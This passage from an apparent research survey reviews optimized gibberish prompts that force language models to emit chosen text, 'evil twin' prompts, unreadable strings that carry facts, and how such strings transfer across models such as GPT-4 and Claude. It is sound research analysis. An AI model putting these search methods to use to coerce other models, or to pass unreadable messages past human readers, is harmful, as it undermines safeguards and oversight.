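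Yao and colleagues also conclude from a theorem that a suitable change to the input can make a model produce any response. The proof replaces every input embedding with the embedding of one chosen token. An attention layer averages lists, and the average of identical lists is the same list, so the layer produces the chosen token's output. The proof is correct for one attention layer, but like the surjectivity theorem, it assumes that inputs can be chosen freely, so it does not cover typed prompts.

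### Ordinary sentences

Cherepanova and Zou ran a much larger test that required the model to produce the exact words. Their harmless targets were the first sentences of 200 Wikipedia articles, 200 news titles and the first sentences of 200 corporate emails. They tested two sizes of Vicuna and two of LLaMA2-Chat. The optimized string was 20 tokens long, with no developer's instructions before it. The table gives the exact-match rates.

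| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News titles | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Overall, the search succeeded in 36% of 2,400 attempts. Vicuna was easier to control than LLaMA 2 on every kind of text. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that training Vicuna to be helpful, using conversations that users had shared, made it more responsive to strange input, but they did not test this. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger LLaMA 2 was harder to control than the smaller one, while the difference between the two Vicuna models could be due to chance.

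The model often kept writing after it had produced the target, adding text that nobody had chosen. After "Pet of the Day: September 27, 2017", LLaMA 2 began to introduce the pet. After one email sentence, it added that the code in the message was a bit difficult to understand.

The published rates may be slightly too high, because two of the 23 examples that Cherepanova and Zou print as successes are not word-for-word matches. For the target "Let me know if you have questions", the model added "any" before "questions", and it left "competitive" out of a sentence about a Ukrainian competitive rower.

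They also tried a looser measure, using a separate model to score how similar each reply was in meaning to the target. Counting every reply that scored above 0.9 as a success raises the rates by 1 to 14 percentage points and brings the overall rate to 44%. Most replies either matched the target perfectly or scored below 0.7, so near misses like the one about the album *Moskva* were not typical. Some failures were far from the target, such as when a string meant to produce a sentence about Eric's oppressive mortgage made Vicuna write a heading about cleaning services.

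### What success depends on

The success rate was much lower for longer targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it was 91% with Vicuna-7B and 71% with LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% with Vicuna-7B and below 10% with LLaMA2-7B.

Some decline is inevitable because a single wrong token spoils an exact match, but this alone would cause a much smaller decline. A success rate of 91% for ten tokens corresponds to about 99% per token, and at that rate a search for 23 tokens would still succeed 80% of the time. So either later tokens must be harder to control than earlier ones, or every token must be harder to control when the target is longer.

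Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly affects the first few tokens, after which the model relies more on what it has already written. This can be only part of the explanation, because the text already written is the beginning of the target, which usually makes the rest easier to predict. Names, dates and other details are the exception, and a longer sentence tends to have more of them, all of which the same 20 tokens must determine.

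Longer strings produced the chosen text more often. When Cherepanova and Zou used 30 tokens instead of 20 with LLaMA2-7B, the exact-match rate rose from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for news titles. With the same model, Yao and colleagues had a success rate of 23% with 10 tokens, 31% with 20 and 65% with 30. A longer string can carry more information, but it also gives the search more tokens to change, and these results don't separate the two effects.

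The third factor is how natural the target is. Cherepanova and Zou found that the kinds of text with lower average perplexity were easier to produce. This is weak evidence, because they compared only four collections of text, which differ in many other ways, and they saw no clear trend among individual sentences. Their test with random strings as targets is more convincing, with a success rate below 3%.

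The search also works better if the model has memorised the target. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, looked for the shortest prompt that would make a model produce a given text. They mostly used the Pythia models, whose training data is public. For almost half of 100 famous quotations, they found a prompt for Pythia-1.4B that was shorter than the quotation. When they reworded the quotations, the share fell to 11%. For sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models' training, they never found a prompt shorter than the sentence.

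A short string can be enough to make a model produce a text it has memorised. Schwarzschild and colleagues added "Iron imper" to the request "Give me a famous quote." and the chat version of Llama 2 replied with a 16-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The added tokens only had to select one of the quotations the model had memorised, whereas a string that produces a new sentence has to supply much more of the content.

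### Comparison with a request to repeat

A user who wants a chat model to write a particular sentence can ask it to repeat the sentence. Cherepanova and Zou compared their optimized strings with the prompt "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. The average conditional perplexities for Wikipedia sentences, converted back from the logarithms they published, are as follows.

| Model | After the optimized string | After the request to repeat |
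|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.7 | 4.8 |

The plain request made the target more likely than the optimized string did with Vicuna, but less likely with LLaMA 2. The same pattern held for news titles and emails.

The LLaMA 2 result may arise because conditional perplexity scores the target as if it came immediately after the prompt. LLaMA 2 tends to open with a polite phrase, such as "Sure! Here's a famous quote" in the example with the quotation. If it does the same when asked to repeat a sentence, the target's first token will have a low probability at the start of the reply, even if the model then repeats the sentence perfectly. Exact-match rates for the plain request would settle this, but Cherepanova and Zou do not give any.

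Searches for readable prompts also tend to produce requests to repeat the target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write fluent prompts that would make another, Llama-3.1 8B, produce an exact string. In some training runs, the first model learned mostly to write "repeat after me" followed by the target. It used other approaches, such as starting a quotation for the second model to finish, only after Li and colleagues penalised prompts similar to those it had already found.

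If a prompt may contain its target text, it is unsurprising that a model can produce almost any target, because it only has to copy. The optimized strings are more interesting because they contain, on average, only about two of the target's tokens.

### Whether the target can be arbitrary

Cherepanova and Zou found gibberish prompts that make a model produce many short, natural sentences. Strings of 20 tokens failed for nearly two thirds of the ordinary targets and almost all of the random ones, so the results don't support their claim that gibberish prompts of this length can produce "any target response".

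Longer strings can produce a wider range of texts. Schwarzschild and colleagues also state that optimized prompts can elicit any output, but they allow prompts longer than the target. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports that a much longer string made LLaMA2-7B-Chat return a preselected number that it had refused to repeat when asked plainly.

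The counting bound does not explain the failures with ordinary sentences. A string of 20 tokens holds 299 bits, which is too few for a target of 23 tokens only if the target needs more than 13 bits per token, a perplexity of about 8,000. Even a news title full of unfamiliar names is unlikely to come close to that.

The bound explains the failures with random targets longer than the string. But Cherepanova and Zou used random targets of various lengths, and the bound does not exclude those of 20 tokens or fewer. A more likely reason for the failures with these shorter targets is that chat models answer nearly every prompt with fluent text, so few prompts produce noise.

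The bound explains one failure in Schwarzschild and colleagues' results but not another. The one it explains is that they drew 100 random targets of 3 to 17 tokens and never found a prompt shorter than the target. With Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, at most about one random target in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt, so even a perfect search would have had at most about a 1 in 500 chance of finding one for any of the 100 targets.

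At 4 bits per token, a 20-token Associated Press sentence takes 80 bits, so the counting bound allows a prompt of six tokens. But Schwarzschild and colleagues never found a prompt of even 19 tokens for such a sentence. The bound is therefore far below the prompt lengths that searches reach in practice.

Some of the searches must have failed even though a suitable string existed. Cherepanova and Zou repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences and LLaMA2-7B with AutoPrompt, the older search method. AutoPrompt succeeded for 15% of the targets and the newer method for 40%, so AutoPrompt missed at least five in eight of the targets for which the newer method had found a string. Nobody knows how many targets the newer method missed. It used about half an hour of one graphics processor's time per target, so a more thorough search would be feasible.

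More recent evidence also suggests that the restriction to real tokens is a serious obstacle. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes searches for inputs that make two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, answer in German. Freely adjustable lists of numbers in 20 positions succeeded for 97% and 93% of 30 prompts, respectively, and did much better than 20 real tokens. The paper concludes that the search over tokens is a limitation. That is plausible, but freely adjustable inputs are easier to search and also include inputs that no combination of tokens can match. When a search for a string that produces a chosen sentence fails, the string may therefore be too hard to find or may not exist. The goal here was also only a language, which is much less demanding than a fixed sentence.

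### Older models and newer ones

The success rates for ordinary sentences come from four chat models from 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The search needs full access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot run it directly on a company's closed models. The measure gives no credit for paraphrases. The rates are also for greedy decoding. If a model draws its tokens at random, a string that makes each token of the chosen text only slightly more likely than the alternatives will often fail.

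No published test of this kind appears to have used ordinary sentences as targets on models from 2025 or 2026. *TROPT* (2026) compares 14 search methods on open models as recent as Gemma 4, but its targets are replies to harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues also tested newer models, but they used readable messages and measured broad properties such as formality.

It is hard to guess whether the rates would be higher or lower today. If Cherepanova and Zou are right that training for helpfulness makes a model easier to control, newer models might be more susceptible, because developers have trained them much more heavily to follow instructions. But developers may also have trained them on more examples of meaningless input, and a model that has learned to ask what the user meant would be harder to control this way.

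## Meaningless strings that do the work of ordinary prompts

Most readable prompts have many acceptable answers. For example, a chat model that draws its tokens at random gives a different description each time someone asks it how stars form. A string that makes the model write one of those descriptions reproduces only part of the prompt's effect. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took on the harder task of finding strings that give every possible answer nearly the same probability as a readable prompt does. They call such a string the prompt's evil twin, "evil" because people can't read it and "twin" because it has a similar effect.

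### The distance between two prompts

To compare two prompts, Melamed and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let $P(a\mid p)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ after prompt $p$. The distance from a readable prompt $p^*$ to a string $p$ is

$$D(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_a P(a\mid p^*)\,\log\frac{P(a\mid p^*)}{P(a\mid p)}.$$

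It is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability. It is large if $p$ makes answers unlikely that $p^*$ often produces.

Suppose a readable prompt asks for a common pet and the model gives only two answers, "dog" with probability 0.8 and "cat" with probability 0.2. String A makes the two equally likely, and string B makes "dog" almost certain.

| Prompt | "dog" | "cat" | Distance from the readable prompt | Probability of eight dogs followed by two cats |
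|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| String A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.00098 |
| String B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.000092 |

For string A, the distance is $0.8\log(0.8/0.5)+0.2\log(0.2/0.5)=0.19$. String B is further away and is a poor twin because it hardly ever produces "cat". It would still pass a test for a fixed text, since greedy decoding would produce "dog" after both string B and the readable prompt.

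A real model has far too many possible answers to add up. Melamed and colleagues therefore draw a sample of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ from the model after the readable prompt, and estimate the distance by an average:

$$\hat D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid p^*)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i\mid p).$$

The first sum doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it. The string with the smallest estimated distance is the one with the largest second sum, which is the string that makes the sample most probable. Finding it is a maximum-likelihood problem. In the table, the sample of eight dogs and two cats has the same proportions as the readable prompt, and strings further from that prompt make the sample less probable. When the sample is a single answer, the problem becomes the one Cherepanova and Zou worked on, which is finding a string that makes the model write a fixed text.

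### How close the twins come

The main test used Vicuna-7B and 100 prompts from the Alpaca collection of instructions, with 100 answers to each prompt. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same answers and asked it to guess the prompt. One prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3. The search found a string ending in "cation of stars efect", which had a distance of 4.4.

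A distance of 4.4 means that a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original prompt. In a 200-token answer, each token is about 2% less probable on average, compared with 8% for GPT-4's guess.

Even so, the claim that twins "provably elicit similar behavior" is too strong. Melamed and colleagues cite Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference in the probability of any set of answers between the two prompts to $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the distance between them. At a distance of 4.4, the limit is 1.48. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so at this distance the inequality doesn't prove that the prompts elicit similar behavior.

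The comparison with GPT-4 also gives the twins an advantage, because the search could measure its progress at every step while GPT-4 could only guess. GPT-4's guess about the stars means roughly the same as the original prompt to a person, but it tends to produce a differently worded answer, which increases the distance. The results also don't show that meaningless strings work better than plain language, because the original prompt is readable and has a distance of zero.

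When the search started from arbitrary tokens, the twin was closer than GPT-4's guess for only 54% of the prompts, compared with 92% when it started from GPT-4's guess. Many of the closest twins are therefore garbled paraphrases. For the question of how cities can become more eco-friendly, one twin still contains the words "making a city more eco".

Some searches failed. For the statement "I started eating healthier.", the distance stayed at about 24 whichever starting point the search used. For a question about the saying "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the search from GPT-4's guess returned it unchanged, at a distance of 1.2, while the search from arbitrary tokens only got down to 36.8.

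Why do these searches return noise at all, when readable prompts with the same effect exist? Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the usual search leaves out half of the problem. It looks for a prompt $q$ that makes the answer $a$ likely, and pays no attention to how likely $q$ is as a piece of text. They propose minimizing both terms of

$$-\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(q).$$

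They tested this on 371 trivia questions with a small Llama model. Their method, which samples prompts instead of always taking the best replacement, found mostly readable questions that made the answer almost as likely as the real question did. For the answer "Roger Federer", it replaced a question about Wimbledon titles with one about an award for the world's best men's player.

Adding the second term to the usual search is not enough. Melamed and colleagues tried a similar penalty, and the twins became more fluent but usually less close. Nando Tezoh and colleagues found that the penalised search still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, and came close to matching their own method only when it started from a fluent guess. Their evidence covers one small model and very short answers. Still, it suggests that the search produces gibberish because it treats readable and unreadable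 strings alike and almost all strings are unreadable, not because the model responds better to gibberish.

### Readable text turned into noise

An unreadable string can replace an instruction. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* whether such a string can also supply facts that a model needs for its answer. They took a readable text, shuffled its words and mixed in exclamation marks. They then used a search to replace tokens, aiming to make Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B as likely as possible to reproduce the original text when asked to translate the string into natural language. A sentence about Carly, who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms, became a string that begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly."

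Duan and colleagues did this for 100 short statements about invented companies and people, which no model could know from training, and for the facts in 100 easy arithmetic problems. They then asked questions in plain English about the unreadable versions. As a control, they asked the same questions about the shuffled texts the search had started from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

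| Model | Invented facts: original | Shuffled | Unreadable | Arithmetic: original | Shuffled | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
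| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The search used only Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. When given the strings it found, the other five models answered 80% of the questions about invented facts correctly on average, compared with 98% when given the original texts. Their accuracy in arithmetic fell from 88% with the original texts to 54% with the strings.

The invented facts are the easier test, because a typical question asks which company launched a new packaging initiative, and the only company name in the string is the answer. Arithmetic requires the model to work out which number belongs to which thing, and performance dropped much more with the unreadable versions there. Duan and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer texts and the reasoning involved, and expect a better search to reduce it.

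Models don't need chat training to do this. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without chat training solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable arithmetic problems after seeing eight worked examples in plain English, compared with 71% and 87% of the original problems.

### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also used unreadable strings to train models. They started with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instructions with good answers, which developers can use to turn a pretrained model into a chat model. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, then converted them into unreadable strings and left the answers in plain English. They trained three pretrained models on these pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on the answers paired with the readable shortened instructions, with random tokens, or with no instruction.

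They then tested every version on normal, readable tasks. In the first test, GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on unreadable instructions with answers from models trained on readable ones. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie. The second test, MixEval, mixes questions with known answers. The overall MixEval scores were as follows:

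| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Training on unreadable instructions worked almost as well as training on readable ones. For the two smaller models, however, training on answers alone also came within about four points of training with readable instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B scored higher without instructions (57.9%) than with readable ones (54.5%). A model learns much of what this training offers from the answers, so the smaller models' scores are weak evidence about the instructions. The result for Llama-3-70B is stronger evidence, because its score was 13 points lower without instructions and the unreadable ones recovered nearly all of that difference.

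The experiment lacks one important control, which is training on shuffled or shortened keywords. If an unreadable instruction still contains "recipe" and "steak", and the answer is a steak recipe, the model can learn from those two words to connect requests with answers.

Duan and colleagues also trained four models on unreadable arithmetic problems and tested them on other unreadable ones. On average, these models solved 31.8% of the problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable problems and 11.9% after training on random tokens. Models can therefore learn to read such strings better, including ones they weren't trained on. But training on unreadable arithmetic did not match training on readable arithmetic, which Duan and colleagues again attributed to the length of the problems.

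### Whether leftover keywords carry the meaning

Duan and colleagues argue that the strings carry meaning that models in general can use, because the strings also work on models and questions that were not used in the search, and as training material. The researchers suggest that a model picks out the words that matter, largely ignores the rest, and infers how those words fit together, partly from the question that follows.

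This explanation gives considerable support to the obvious objection that the strings are only ordinary keywords buried in nonsense. The string about Carly contains all three numbers and the words "starfish", "seastar", "collected" and "arms". Someone who read it together with a question about the total number of arms could reasonably guess the sum. Many twins contain similar keywords. Even a twin that began as arbitrary tokens can contain translated ones. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", one twin has "nuclear", a fragment starting with the Spanish "Cuando" (when) and most of a Russian word for "used".

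The shuffled texts in Duan and colleagues' table are the best control for this objection. Although these texts contain all the original words, the five models outside the search answered only 54% of the questions about invented facts with them. They answered 27% of the arithmetic problems, half as many as with the unreadable versions. So the search restored something that shuffling had destroyed, perhaps information about which words belong together. The arithmetic gap shrank from 27 to 18 percentage points when the models received the text in one message and the question in the next.

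In a second control, Duan and colleagues kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of each problem's tokens, with or without random tokens in between. Llama-3-70B reached 28% accuracy on the best of these versions, compared with 75% on the unreadable strings. This control is less convincing than it looks. In the one example they print, even the version with 70% of the tokens omits the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem and is present in the unreadable string.

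They also tried a search that could not use any of the original words, and report much worse results. This is strong evidence that the words are necessary, at least for strings that this kind of search can find.

Experiments on other strings also suggest that keywords are only part of the explanation. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) shuffled the tokens of ten-token optimized strings for the open model Pythia-6.9B. The new output shared almost no words with the old, scoring 0.03 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. If the strings were just collections of keywords, shuffling should have changed the output less. Overlap was similarly low for shuffled readable prompts, at 0.02, so in this respect the strings resemble ordinary language.

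Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens in the twins and the original prompts with a marker for an unknown word. The replacements generally changed the model's answers more in the twins. This suggests that a twin's effect doesn't come from only a few keywords, because if it did, most replacements would have had no effect. The marker is an unusual token, which may account for some of the change, but it would have affected the original prompts as well.

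The objection is therefore right about where most of the content comes from, but the surrounding tokens and their order also affect the result. A string can look like noise to a person because its useful words are scattered, misspelt or in several languages, but a model can still use them.

### What transfer shows

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B to 13 other chat models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 graded how faithfully each reply answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top grade for 71 of the twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62, Claude 3 Sonnet for 54 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. The remaining models each got it for more than 50.

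A string that works on several models cannot depend only on the quirks of one model's weights. Some of these models are closely related, since Vicuna-7B is Llama 2 with further training, but Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude were developed separately. However, the grades are a looser measure than the KL divergence. A model that responds to "stars" with a good explanation of how they form would get the top grade, even if its answers differed greatly from the usual ones. The test also left out the original prompts, so it does not show how far below a normal result 62 or 75 is.

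A second test used the distance itself to measure how well twins transfer between the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. Twins matched less closely on a model other than the one they were found on, so shared data isn't enough for them to transfer without loss. On the model with 6.9 billion parameters, twins found on that model had an average distance of 19.7, and twins found on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, averaged 28.5. On the smallest model, its own twins averaged 13.3 and those from the larger model averaged 18.0.

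Part of a twin's effect is specific to the model on which the search ran. Compared with the new model's own twins, transferred twins were 35% further away when moved from a large model to a small one, and 44% further away when moved from small to large. Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins transfer well from large models to small ones and badly in the other direction, but they compared each twin's distance on the new model with its distance on the old one. Distances tend to be lower on small models anyway, and most of the asymmetry disappears when transferred twins are compared with the new model's own.

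Shared vocabularies don't explain transfer either. The twins got the top grade 64 times with Llama 2, which has the same vocabulary as Vicuna, and 75 times with Gemini Pro, which splits text into different tokens than Vicuna does.

Older experiments with prompts for specific tasks gave similar results. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, found that gibberish prompts for classifying text or changing its style kept much of their effect when used on other models, and inferred that models have "shared structures for prompting". Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, searched for five-token prompts that make a model complete facts, such as where a person died, and tested them on 15 models. Prompts found using BERT, a model that fills in blanks, retrieved 50% of the facts from BERT. The same prompts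 retrieved 32% from RoBERTa, compared with 40% for prompts found using RoBERTa itself, and 16% from DistilBERT, compared with 30% for prompts found using DistilBERT.

The prompts lost a larger share of their effect on DistilBERT than on RoBERTa, even though DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT with the same vocabulary and training data, while RoBERTa has a different vocabulary and ten times as much training text. None of these transferred prompts did very well, since always guessing the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 27%.

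The same study tested prompts made of freely chosen lists of numbers in place of token embeddings. These worked better than tokens on most of the models they were made for, but retrieved less than 5% of the facts on unrelated models. Strings of tokens do transfer, probably because a token stands for a piece of text that other models have also read, whereas the position of an embedding is arbitrary and differs from one model to the next.

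If so, prompts with more real words should transfer better, but the results are mixed. The prompts that transferred best came from a search using both BERT and T5. Real words made up 86% of these prompts, compared with 82% for BERT alone and 72% for T5 alone. But prompts from another pair of models had 89% real words and transferred no better than those from BERT alone.

The most recent evidence comes from text that a model deliberately made hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to condense documents for other models, using symbols, abbreviations and several languages at once. The condensed texts had a perplexity of 177, measured with Llama-3-8B, compared with 10 for the originals. University students answered fewer questions correctly from them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

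Zhu and colleagues then had six models answer questions about each other's condensed texts. The models scored 93% to 97% with the original texts, 89% to 94% with texts condensed by GPT-5.4, and 69% to 77% with texts condensed by Kimi. On Kimi's texts, Gemini scored highest and Kimi itself scored lowest. This is evidence against the condensed texts being private codes, since each model should then read its own best. Scores seem to depend more on how much recognisable content the writer preserved than on whether the reader is the same model.

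Zhu and colleagues suggest that condensed texts produced by one model work on others because the models' training data overlaps. Overlap is also the most plausible explanation for why optimized strings transfer between models. These studies don't test this explanation directly, since their models either differ in design, size and training data all at once or, like the Pythia models, share all their training data. A proper test would compare models of the same design trained on texts that don't overlap.

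## What the strings contain and how models process them

The tests on evil twins and unreadable texts indicated that keywords supply most of a string's content but not all of its effect. One explanation is that the other tokens are filler, present only because the search had to put something in every position. If so, most tokens should be easy to delete or replace, and the few that matter should be recognisably related to the output. The other explanation is that many tokens act together and few of them have much effect alone, in which case most changes should stop the string from working.

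### Which tokens the strings contain

One string that Cherepanova and Zou published makes the larger LLaMA 2 write "Lake Mathews is a census-designated place in Riverside County, California". It begins "Mateties is ein lake census localidad Californiaicion gebied". This is close to a rough draft of the sentence in several languages, with the start of the lake's name, the words "lake", "census" and "California", the Spanish for a place (*localidad*) and the Dutch for an area (*gebied*). Riverside County does not appear anywhere in the string, so the model must have added it.

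On average, a 20-token string contains only about two tokens from its target, but this probably understates the overlap. The count leaves out translations and treats "lake" and "Lake" as different tokens. Cherepanova and Zou found no significant correlation between the number of shared tokens and success (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). Keywords may still help, because differences in target length could hide their effect. Longer targets have more tokens to share but are also harder to produce.

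Other tokens indicate the kind of text rather than its subject. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contain "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki", although none of the target sentences do. Strings for news titles sometimes contain "news" or "title". These tokens are also keywords, and they probably work much as a request for an encyclopedia entry or a headline would.

Fragments of words can have a similar effect. In their paper on evil twins, Melamed and colleagues mention the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which made the image generator DALL-E 2 draw birds. The philosopher Raphaël Millière pointed out that it resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families.

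Optimized strings also contain rarer tokens than readable prompts do. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for twins on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that its strings would contain no fragments. For the prompt "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", they found a string on this model that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". In both the twins and the readable prompts, nouns were the largest group of tokens overall, and punctuation was the largest group among the most influential tokens.

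For the two models whose training data they could compare with the tokens, most of the twins' tokens were rarer than those in the readable prompts. They suggest that training has adjusted rare tokens less, which may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick rare ones. The twins also used tokens more evenly than the readable prompts did, which fits this explanation. On a scale where 1 means that all tokens are equally common, the twins scored 0.90 and 0.93 for the two models, and the readable prompts scored 0.71 and 0.80.

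Cherepanova and Zou also measured how predictable whole strings are to LLaMA2-7B.

| Measure | Optimized strings | Random strings | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, as published | 11.73 | 11.56 | 4.10 |
| Perplexity, if those are logarithms | 124,000 | 105,000 | 60 |
| Conditional entropy | 13.08 | 13.35 | 12.06 |

The published perplexities must be logarithms, because random tokens from this vocabulary should have a perplexity of at least 32,000. By this measure, optimized strings are as unlikely as random tokens. This fits both accounts, since a few keywords scattered among unrelated tokens would also be very hard to predict.

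Conditional entropy measures how uncertain a token $Y$ is once the token $X$ before it is known:

$$H(Y\mid X)=-\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)}$$

Cherepanova and Zou conclude from the slightly lower value for optimized strings that these strings have some internal order. The conclusion may be right, but the values look too high for this formula. An entropy of 13.08 bits would require a typical token to have more than 8,000 successors, but the 800 strings for one model contain only 16,000 tokens. The values are closer to those expected for the variety of single tokens or pairs in the collection. If that is what they measure, the lower value shows that optimized strings reuse certain tokens, such as "wiki", but not that one token helps to predict the next.

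### Deleting tokens

Cherepanova and Zou tested how often successful strings still work after small changes. Removing or replacing a single randomly chosen token made over 70% of them fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. Reordering the tokens did slightly less damage, but over 95% of the strings failed once at least four tokens had moved.

Removing one token at random breaks more than 70% of the strings, so on average at least 14 of the 20 tokens in a string are necessary. If only two tokens mattered, removing one at random would break 10% of the strings.

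Removing all the punctuation from the strings for LLaMA 2 made 97% of them fail, and Cherepanova and Zou propose this as a simple defence. But the strings are full of brackets and other symbols, and removing any two tokens is enough to break most of them, so this result doesn't show that punctuation has a special role.

Rakotonirina and colleagues found more filler. They took 208 ten-token strings that each made the pretrained model Pythia-6.9B write a particular continuation of about eight tokens, and deleted tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average, so about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and similar tokens made up 47% of the deleted tokens, compared with 24% of those that remained. The researchers attribute the unnecessary tokens to the fixed length of the strings.

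The amount of filler varied between models. At least one token was unnecessary in 86% of the strings for the larger Pythia-12B, but in only 27% of those for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the study's only chat-trained model. Cherepanova and Zou's very fragile strings were also for chat models. It may be harder to make a chat model write a chosen text, which would leave less room for filler, but one model is too few to tell.

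The last token was almost always necessary. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the strings never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data. But the pair formed by a string's last token and the output's first token is typically about as common as pairs in normal text. For example, one string ends "pursuing Somerset where", and the model continues "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London". In a chat program, the template puts other tokens between the string and the reply, so this link may matter less.

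Melamed, McCabe and Huang also removed tokens one at a time, but measured how far the model's answers moved, using the same distance as for evil twins. These are the three largest effects for the sentence about Tom and for its twin:

| Prompt | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Final full stop: 14.8 | "Tom": 7.7 | "played": 2.1 |
| Twin | Final full stop: 16.2 | "Bee": 2.8 | "dancers": 0.7 |

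The full stop matters so much in both because, without it, the model has to finish the sentence instead of starting a new one. More generally, one token had by far the largest effect and most of the others had very little. This supports the idea that most tokens are filler, but the twin about Tom fits poorly with the idea of keywords, because it contains the word "Tom" and yet that word is not among its three most influential tokens.

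### Replacing and reordering tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each token in the shortened strings with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. For 76% of the original tokens, at least one substitute left the output unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303 but the median was 15, so some tokens were much easier to replace than most.

When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be related to it in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". These tokens are keywords in the ordinary sense. Tokens with many substitutes could often be replaced by unrelated word fragments, numbers or surnames. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these tokens fillers, but deleting any one of them from a shortened string changes the output. They may keep other tokens the right distance apart, or indicate that some number or name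 belongs in that position.

Even with these fillers, the strings are fragile. On average, only 303 of 10,000 common tokens (3%) can replace a token in the string without changing the output.

People can often recognise the keywords in hindsight. The four researchers read each string alongside its output and marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. At least three of the four researchers agreed on about 90% of a sample of 50 tokens.

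Some replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to the largest city in Canada. To see how general this was, Rakotonirina and colleagues examined the 3% of replacements that changed exactly one word of the output. In 59% of these, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one, which is modestly above the 50% or so expected by chance.

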